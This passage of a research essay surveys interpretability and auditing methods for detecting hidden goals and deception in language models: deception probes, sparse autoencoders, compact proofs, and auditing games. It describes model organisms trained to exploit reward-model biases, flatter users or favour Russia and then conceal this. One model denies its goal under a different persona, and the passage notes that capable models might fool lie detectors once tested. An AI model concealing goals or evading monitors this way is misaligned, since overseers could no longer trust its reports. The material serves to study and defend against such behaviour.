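One way to check such claims is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. But when they replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the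 rhyme did not change. The description apparently captured something that influenced the poem, but it couldn't replace the activation. The researchers advise using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

They also suggest that a model may hold some information in a form it can't express in language. For instance, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

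### What a model can say, and what it does without saying

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the boundary between what a model can put into words and everything else it computes. In neuroscience, "global workspace" refers to information that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), gives the example of a person who is aware of planning where to go shopping but doesn't notice other circuits in the brain adjusting their posture.

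The researchers measured how a small change to an activation affects what the model writes later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a grid of numbers J for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then by W, the table that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible words:

word scores = W J h

The full method also rescales the result. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation tends to make the model say at some point, across many different contexts. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J.

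For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, such replacements made the predicted answer the top-ranked one 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

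The patterns that the lens can read form what the researchers call the workspace. Typically about 25 of them are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but the model seems to rely on them for much of its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers took the pattern for an unstated intermediate step in answering a question and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part had only 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the workspace.

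This makes the other tools' scores harder to interpret. If a tenth of the variance can carry most of a model's deliberate reasoning, the 20–40% that NLAs leave unexplained is easily large enough to contain a plan. It might also be mostly grammar and bookkeeping, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

Other experiments showed how much a model can do without using the workspace. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could spot a French sentence inserted into it. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no count of the characters appeared in the lens. The count appeared when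 someone asked how long the line was. Removing the ten strongest workspace patterns at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced two-step reasoning to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or the classification of a text's mood.

A harmful goal could be on either side of this boundary. If the model worked out a new plan in several steps, as it does for the spider question, the lens would have a fair chance of showing it. A habit of resolving doubtful payments in the model's own favour would be more like breaking lines at the right width, which the model does automatically. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough, partly because training might reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it becomes automatic.

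The lens also shows little that is readable in the first third of the network. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and it lists them without showing how they relate. An inspector who saw "humans", "prevent" and "shutdown" would not know who was supposed to prevent what.

### Explanations that have to survive a test

Researchers also need a way to tell a correct explanation of a network from one that merely sounds plausible. Redwood Research introduced a method for this in 2022, called causal scrubbing. If one part of a network tracks only whether the subject of a sentence is plural, then replacing its activation with one from any other sentence with a plural subject should make no difference. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can take activations from random sentences. The researchers make all these replacements at once and measure how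 much of the network's performance remains. They tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences.

Causal scrubbing measures average performance on a sample of inputs, so an explanation could pass while missing something that happens only on rare inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, assuming that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower accuracy the most.

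The researchers trained 151 networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and, going by its published dimensions, 8,320 weights. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers worked out that a network pays more attention to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as the one just below it, and then copies the number it attends to most.

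The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. That is feasible here but impossible in practice for a language model. A compact proof uses the explanation to avoid most of the checking. For example, if the order of the four numbers hardly matters, the proof can cover many orderings together, as long as it allows for the worst effect that order could have. The table shows three of the proofs and the accuracy each could guarantee.

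| What the proof uses | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input tested | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation of how those paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The network's accuracy is the same throughout, but the shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is slightly wrong, or at least incomplete. With a cruder treatment of the unexplained part, some of the short proofs guaranteed as little as 0.0003%.

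This problem gets worse in larger networks because the unexplained remainder, which Gross and colleagues call "structureless" error, can grow at every step of a proof. If each layer could at worst double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about a thousand and sixty layers by about 10¹⁸. In practice the errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't use that fact unless someone can explain why it happens. Worst-case bounds may be too pessimistic for an engineer who wants a usually reliable product, but they suit an inspector better because a deceptive model could be harmless on average and dangerous in the one case that matters.

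Progress since 2024 has been modest. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition and related algebra, but people still have to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about attention on one input and proves that they hold for a range of nearby inputs. It does this for up to four layers of a synthetic network, and its case-study model has 1,218 weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check narrow claims about individual circuits and does not try to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) surveys this kind of work and concludes that proof and verification methods are still limited to small models.

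### Counting the work

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights, roughly 120 million times as many as the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Nobody would read a model weight by weight, but calculating how long that would take, at 2,000 working hours a year, gives a sense of scale for the alternatives.

| Task | Time for one person |
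|---|---|
| Read 34 million features, one minute each | about 280 years |
| Read every pair of those features (about 580 trillion), one minute each | about 4.8 billion years |
| Read a trillion weights, one second each | about 139,000 years |

A staff of 280 could finish the work in a year, which would be a small effort for an agreement with a superintelligence. Leaving out the dead features reduces the work to about 100 person-years. But the dictionary covered only the middle layer of a 2024 model. If a current model needed a dictionary of the same size for each of sixty layers, the total would be about 6,000 person-years, although crosscoders might reduce this by sharing features between layers.

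Inspectors would also want to look at combinations of features, because several that look harmless might together make up a harmful tendency. Even without the dead features, there are about 70 trillion pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Most pairs will rarely or never be active together, however. With 300 active features at one word fragment, there are at most 44,850 pairs to consider there. But inspectors can only find out which combinations occur by running the model, and they can't run it on every input.

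Reading an NLA's descriptions also takes time. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each activation it describes. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would produce five million tokens, which would take a person roughly 250 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run their tool on every token of anything much longer. Other AI systems could do much of the reading, if inspectors had reason to trust them.

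### Reading only the part that matters

Inspectors may not need to read every feature, because they can sample features the way they sample cans of plutonium. If 100 of the 12 million working features in a dictionary were involved in a harmful goal, inspectors who read 270,000 features at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. Reading that many would take one person a little over two years, and searching for suspicious topics should be much quicker than picking at random. The amount of reading is probably not the main obstacle.

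Inspecting a random sample of cans works because every can is in the store. A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance may have no entry for the goal, in which case reading more entries won't help. The inspectors would also have to recognise the goal. They can identify an empty can by measuring it, but they might mistake a slight preference for plans that give the model more access for ordinary helpfulness, even if its label were accurate.

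The workspace offers a more promising reason to think that reading only part of a model could be enough. Taking power from humans would presumably be new to a model and require many steps, and Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer two-step questions without its workspace. If a superhuman model also needed a workspace to plan, inspectors could concentrate on that small, fairly readable part of its activations and ignore most of the rest. They would also have to read what the model writes. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working on maths problems, removing the workspace did much less harm, apparently because the written working served some of the same purpose.

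The assumption may not hold for a superhuman model. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict in advance whether a given task will use the workspace. People do many things automatically that once took concentration, and a more capable model might do automatically what current models have to work out step by step. Inspectors could test for this by removing the workspace and checking whether the model can still plan. But they could only test it on tasks they had thought of, and a strategy for breaking the agreement might depend on abilities they hadn't thought to test.

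Inspectors would therefore need some assurance about the part of the model they had not read. It would be enough to show that, even in the worst case, this part could not make the model break the agreement on its own. Compact proofs make this kind of claim, which could be easier to prove than a full account of the model because it concerns only one sort of behaviour. But the method works only for properties that someone can define mathematically, and nobody has yet defined "seizing power" as precisely as one can define "picks the largest of four numbers".

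## Whether findings carry over to new data, new models and superhuman systems

Inspectors of a superhuman model would have to use tools that researchers had developed on other models. For example, researchers train a deception probe on lies they have already collected and labelled, mostly from weaker systems. The lies that matter to a treaty might look quite different. Researchers have tested many probes on unfamiliar data, and some have checked what carries over from one model to another. Networks that play chess and Go are the clearest test cases for whether people can read the internals of a system that outperforms them.

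### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

A plain linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Some of the correlations it learns may exist only by chance in its training examples and not hold in new data. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would help by providing a dictionary of features that match real concepts, because a probe limited to a few of those features would be less likely to learn chance correlations.

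In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect when the user wanted to cause harm, even if a "jailbreak" (text meant to get around the model's refusals) disguised the request. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to repeat a nasty text in capitals.

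The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The plain probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that could use only one feature from the sparse autoencoder failed to fit even the training data. Probes with about twenty features fitted it and worked on further prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new ones, partly because the autoencoder had lost some of the information in the activations. Plain probes trained on its reconstructions scored almost the same on familiar prompts as those trained on the original activations, but 0.048 lower on the new ones.

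The autoencoder was more useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers cleaned up such differences before their comparison, which probably helped the plain probe too. They then cut back their research on sparse autoencoders.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that this was not a fair test, because even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not lead to probes that generalise better. He said a fairer experiment would let people read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that several other practical uses of sparse autoencoders had also failed, and that a gap this large suggested the dictionary had missed the right concepts. Marks's test is closer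 to a treaty inspection, because inspectors would have no labelled examples of the goal they were looking for and would have to judge the features by reading them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar result to DeepMind's. It found that no combination of ordinary methods with probes built on sparse autoencoders consistently beat the ordinary methods alone. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers admit that promising early results repeatedly misled them, and that the gains disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

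A more basic check is to test a sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features the experimenters chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained around 71% of the variance. Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features explained at least 65% of the variance, but this result gives little assurance that its features are the ones the model uses.

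In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so an inspector who finds interpretable features in a model can't assume that those features reveal what the model learned.

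Labels for deception can also fail when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) put models in situations where lying helped them reach a goal. Features automatically labelled "deception" rarely activated, and steering with more than 100 such features did not stop the lying. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across unlabelled features distinguished deceptive responses from compliant ones. These findings, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that the activations contained useful information that the labels missed.

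### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published what became a standard method for detecting deception with plain probes. According to Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the training data consist of pairs of identical true facts. One copy comes with standing instructions for the model to be honest, and the other with instructions to be deceptive. Each fact stops five words before its end, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe learns to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions. Apollo then tested its probes on different material, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

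Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold using the pooled scores of individual word fragments instead of each response's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The false-alarm rate was also measured on ordinary chatbot answers, and honest answers in tense situations might set off the probe more often.

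Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on models they had trained to lie. One behaved as though the user was female but denied having any information about the user's gender. Another invented academic citations and denied doing so. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method had a median score of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. The score of a new probe, which reads a model's activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

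A separate language model that read the liars' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A treaty would need claims roughly like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability", and the researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims.

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, another safety organisation, got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that anyone can identify from the transcript alone. In a typical example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "yes" when the user asks if it was accurate. Their more elaborate probes read several layers and many words at once. After a model responds, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?"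 and compare the probe's scores for "yes" and "no".

The researchers tested the probe on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had designed to lie, and on an eighth model of their own. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. But a much simpler method did about as well. They asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured the probability it gave each answer before it responded. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so on these models the probe added little to what the answer probabilities already showed.

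The eighth model is the most worrying for treaty inspectors. The researchers trained it to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal. The weights were the same in both tests, so inspectors who questioned only the free-user persona would have cleared the model.

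### Good scores and poor detection

AUROC can make a detector look much better than it would be in an inspection. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest replies and 1,000 lies, with higher scores meaning a reply is more likely to be a lie. If 20 honest replies score higher than every lie, and the other 980 score lower than every lie, the AUROC is 0.98. But an inspector who allows false alarms on only 1% of honest replies, or ten of them, must set the threshold above the score of every lie, so the probe catches none.

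*AgentDecept* (2026) reported a less extreme result from testing probes on transcripts of AI agents working under pressure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified claims. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

Bayes' rule shows what such rates would mean for inspectors who were initially 50% sure that a model was harmful. The last column is calculated as if a single clean result were the whole inspection.

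| Test | Deception caught | False alarms | Suspicion left, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 4% |
| Apollo's probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 21% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 31% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 45% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials to business customers | 94% | 2% | 6% |
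| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials to free users | 2% | 2% | 50% |

These rates are for single replies or transcripts. Inspectors could ask a model thousands of questions, but asking more in the free-user persona would probably have produced only more clean results.

Probes also make mistakes for systematic reasons. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined what earlier probes were detecting. In most training data, true answers are also the most likely answers and the ones that follow instructions, so a probe could learn either of those properties instead of truth. The researchers built tests that separate truth from these properties. In one, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it.

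Other tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or had the model play a character who privately held a false belief. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Many also failed on a set of 8,916 responses, half of them from models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts.

A probe trained on data without these coincidences passed all three tests, so the failures seem fixable once someone has identified the confusion. But inspectors of an unfamiliar model would have to worry about confusions that nobody has thought to test for.

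Deception may also not be a single thing that one probe can detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception, and in 8 of 16 cases the matching probe was among the three best for its type. Some types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests a shared signal, but a probe trained on one type can't be relied on to detect the others.

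### Why real lies are hard to collect

Better training data helped in several of these studies, but researchers can't easily collect more examples of the deception that inspectors care about, because nobody has a collection of highly capable models known to be lying about harmful goals. Researchers instead tell a model to lie, put it under pressure, or train it to lie.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are rarer and may be harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examined deceptive responses from two Llama models. Of these, 271 of 2,979 were uninstructed for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely separated uninstructed lies from truthful responses. Since 96% of the larger model's deceptive responses were instructed,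 a detector could miss every uninstructed lie and still catch 96% overall.

Some spontaneous lies are easier to find. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 such questions as a test. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is encouraging because the researchers had not planted the behaviour. But they used only answers that another model rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, and the doubtful answers they left out would presumably have been harder to classify.

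A false statement may not be a lie. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might come to believe this or just repeat it by reflex. A lie detector should not flag the statement in either case. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. In one family, a model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Some of the apparent failures and successes of lie detectors may therefore be due to mislabeled statements.

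Researchers can try to establish what a model believes before they label its answer. They might look for the belief in the model's written reasoning, or give the model a task that depends on the belief but doesn't mention it. For example, a translation into French can show what the model believes about the speaker's gender, because some word endings depend on it. Cooney and colleagues trained two versions of a model to hold a planted belief, and the stronger version acted on it in 78% of unfamiliar scenarios.

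This is circular, as they acknowledge, because anyone who proves that a model is lying has already detected the lie by some method. The dataset therefore misses the best-hidden lies, so detection rates measured on it are probably too high.

### Moving to another model

Researchers usually can't copy a probe from one model to another. The five-hundredth number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the five-hundredth in another's, and the two lists may differ in length. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of 31 models. They also trained new probes for each version they had trained to lie, even though those versions began as copies of models they had already studied.

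Models trained separately sometimes represent the same concepts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five copies of the same small model, each trained from a different random start. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that responded to the same text, but single neurons are a poor guide to features.

Findings about circuits also carry over only in part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) studied small networks that learn a kind of algebra related to modular addition. The networks all used methods from one family, but which of those methods a particular network used was arbitrary. An inspector who understood one network would know what sort of mechanism to look for in the next, but would still have to work out which methods that network used.

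Training data carry over to new models more easily than probes do. Because the transcripts in Telling FIBS contain the evidence that a statement is false, their labels should hold for any model that can follow them. Hollinsworth and colleagues could therefore use one dataset, and mostly the same settings, to train probes on nine models. Labels that depend on what a particular model believes must be remade for each model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on three kinds of lie left out of their training, but it has data for all three from only one of its four models.

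The best design for a probe can also change with the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how well probes spot agents that are secretly pursuing a second task. They found little difference between simple and elaborate probes on the larger Qwen and Nemotron models, but on Kimi K3, a newer model, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and the more elaborate ones 0.98. They could measure this because they had labelled transcripts from Kimi K3. Inspectors without labelled examples from the model they were inspecting would not know which probe to trust.

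A lie detector may not need retraining after small changes to the model it monitors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* trained models further while a lie detector checked their responses. The detector read the original model's activations, even though the changed model had written the responses. Retraining the detector on the changed model's activations left the share of undetected deception unchanged, within the margin of error. This result covers only one kind of further training, though. Cooney and colleagues found that their "did you lie?" probe did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models told to hide one.

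Researchers can also run one model's transcript through a second model and probe the second model's activations. *AgentDecept* did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini, using a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. This doesn't require Gemini's weights, but the probe can use only what Gemini wrote and did. It cannot find information that was encoded in Gemini's activations but left out of the transcript, which is what inspectors would hope to find by obtaining the weights.

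Larger models have so far been easier to probe, at least when they are told to lie. Cooney and colleagues studied 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. A possible reason is that capable models represent the difference between truth and falsehood more clearly. If the trend continued, a superhuman model might be easier to probe than current ones. But Cooney and colleagues say it is an open question whether the trend also holds for models that learned to lie in training.

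### Networks that outplay every human

A network that outperforms humans may use concepts that humans lack. This is hard to test with language models because people disagree about how far they outperform experts. Chess and Go avoid this problem because game results show who is better.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had acquired human ideas about the game. They took concepts such as material advantage, mobility and king safety, most of which an ordinary chess program calculates, and trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations at each layer and at many points during its training. The probes predicted many of the concepts well, and did much better after AlphaZero's training than before it.

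Probes showed that AlphaZero, a superhuman chess network trained without human games, still represented a good deal of human chess knowledge. But researchers have to choose a probe's concept beforehand, so these probes could not show what AlphaZero had learned that grandmasters did not know. Its advantage over grandmasters presumably depends partly on that knowledge.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for the missing concepts by searching AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones. They discarded patterns that were common in human games and kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles based on the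 same concepts.

This is good evidence that people can learn things from a network that no human yet knows. But it is little help in estimating how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were teachable. The four grandmasters were also a small sample, and they were among the best players in the world. Treaty inspectors could not limit themselves to teachable concepts, because a harmful plan might depend on the others. They would also have no equivalent of AlphaZero's solutions against which to check their understanding of a concept.

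Go programs provide a different kind of evidence, about defects in superhuman systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go badly. Its main trick is to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The method could also beat other superhuman Go programs.

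Professionals had trained with such programs for years and had apparently not noticed a weakness that an amateur could exploit. The programs' excellent results in ordinary games did not reveal it either. The researchers found it by having a computer search for positions that KataGo handled badly, without needing to understand the network first.

An attacker that played much worse than KataGo still found a serious defect in it, which is partly good news for inspectors. A similar search might reveal situations in which a superhuman language model breaks an agreement, even if nobody can follow the rest of its thinking. However, the search requires a way to recognise violations, and a subtle step towards seizing power might be harder to recognise than a lost game of Go.

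The defect proved hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions people constructed to show the attack. The second was a version that the researchers trained against a succession of new attackers, and the third was a Go program they built with a different kind of network. They then trained fresh attackers against each defence. The attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the same trick. If inspectors found a harmful tendency and developers trained it away, both would have to check for variations that the training had missed.

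Training rewarded AlphaZero and KataGo only for their results on the board, so they had no motive to hide what they were doing. They also received no information about whether anyone was studying them. Researchers could therefore take AlphaZero's activations at face value, and KataGo played the same way in a test as in any other game. A superhuman language model with a harmful goal might produce misleading activations and behave differently when tested. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model could recognise when a lie detector is being tested and tell lies that are easy to catch, then tell subtler ones once the detector is in use.

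## Tests on models with deliberately planted goals

Researchers can measure how often an inspection finds a harmful goal only if they know which models have one. With an ordinary model nobody knows, so when an audit finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the auditors missed it. In an auditing game, a "red team" plants a goal in a model and a "blue team" tries to find it, so researchers can check the blue team's findings against what the red team planted. If the red team also submits harmless models, researchers can also measure false alarms.

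AI researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed testing audits on such models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and several later studies build on their method.

### A goal that the training data described

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a language model can sometimes score well with answers that aren't what people want. Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting these mistakes to score well.

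Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, describe its training. The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that first trained on text including documents about an invented academic paper. The paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor, are not. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors win only if they find the common cause of these behaviors, so noticing that the model puts chocolate in its recipes isn't enough.

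*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques they used, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to examining which features were active. The training data also mattered a great deal. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools helped auditors succeed by leading them from the model's odd behaviour back to the data that caused it.

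Three wins in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, because the sample is so small. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would have done with a different goal.

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

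If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, 17 runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct report. But someone would still have to pick it out from the sixteen or so wrong ones. The organisers of a game can check each report against the known answer, whereas inspectors of a real model would have to test every report some other way.

The agents' success also depended on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than an elaborate way to search the training data. That would seriously limit its use to treaty inspectors who receive a model's weights without its training records, or who are looking for a goal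 that no document described.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA, their tool for describing activations in words, on general text with no documents about the Oxford paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time with an NLA. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that called this a known bias of reward models.

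This is better evidence that a tool can read a hidden aim from activations, although two details of the experiment probably helped it succeed. The part of the NLA that writes descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper. The researchers think that training the NLA brought out this knowledge. They also placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not what connected them. Inspectors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, although they could train NLAs at several.

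Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with only first-stage data searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. NLAs helped these agents, but were almost a distraction for those with only first-stage data.

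### AuditBench

A test on a single model can show only that auditors sometimes find one particular goal. Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare auditing tools across many models. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third praises the work of Anthropic's researchers without criticism but treats everyone else normally.

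For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing it. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one and two levels of concealment, this produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives its success rate across all 56 models.

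| Tool given to the agent, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
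| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, and without a helper model they were no better than ordinary chat. The agent used them poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use text completion, it never did. When it could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words that the tested model would probably have written anyway. The helper model wrote many different prompts for the agent and returned all the answers at once.

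Varied prompts help because a hidden behaviour may appear only in situations that an auditor wouldn't think to try. With ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered the behaviour of the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of conversations, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and noticed that the model treated it differently depending on the company. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs against one version of the model and 14 of 16 against another.

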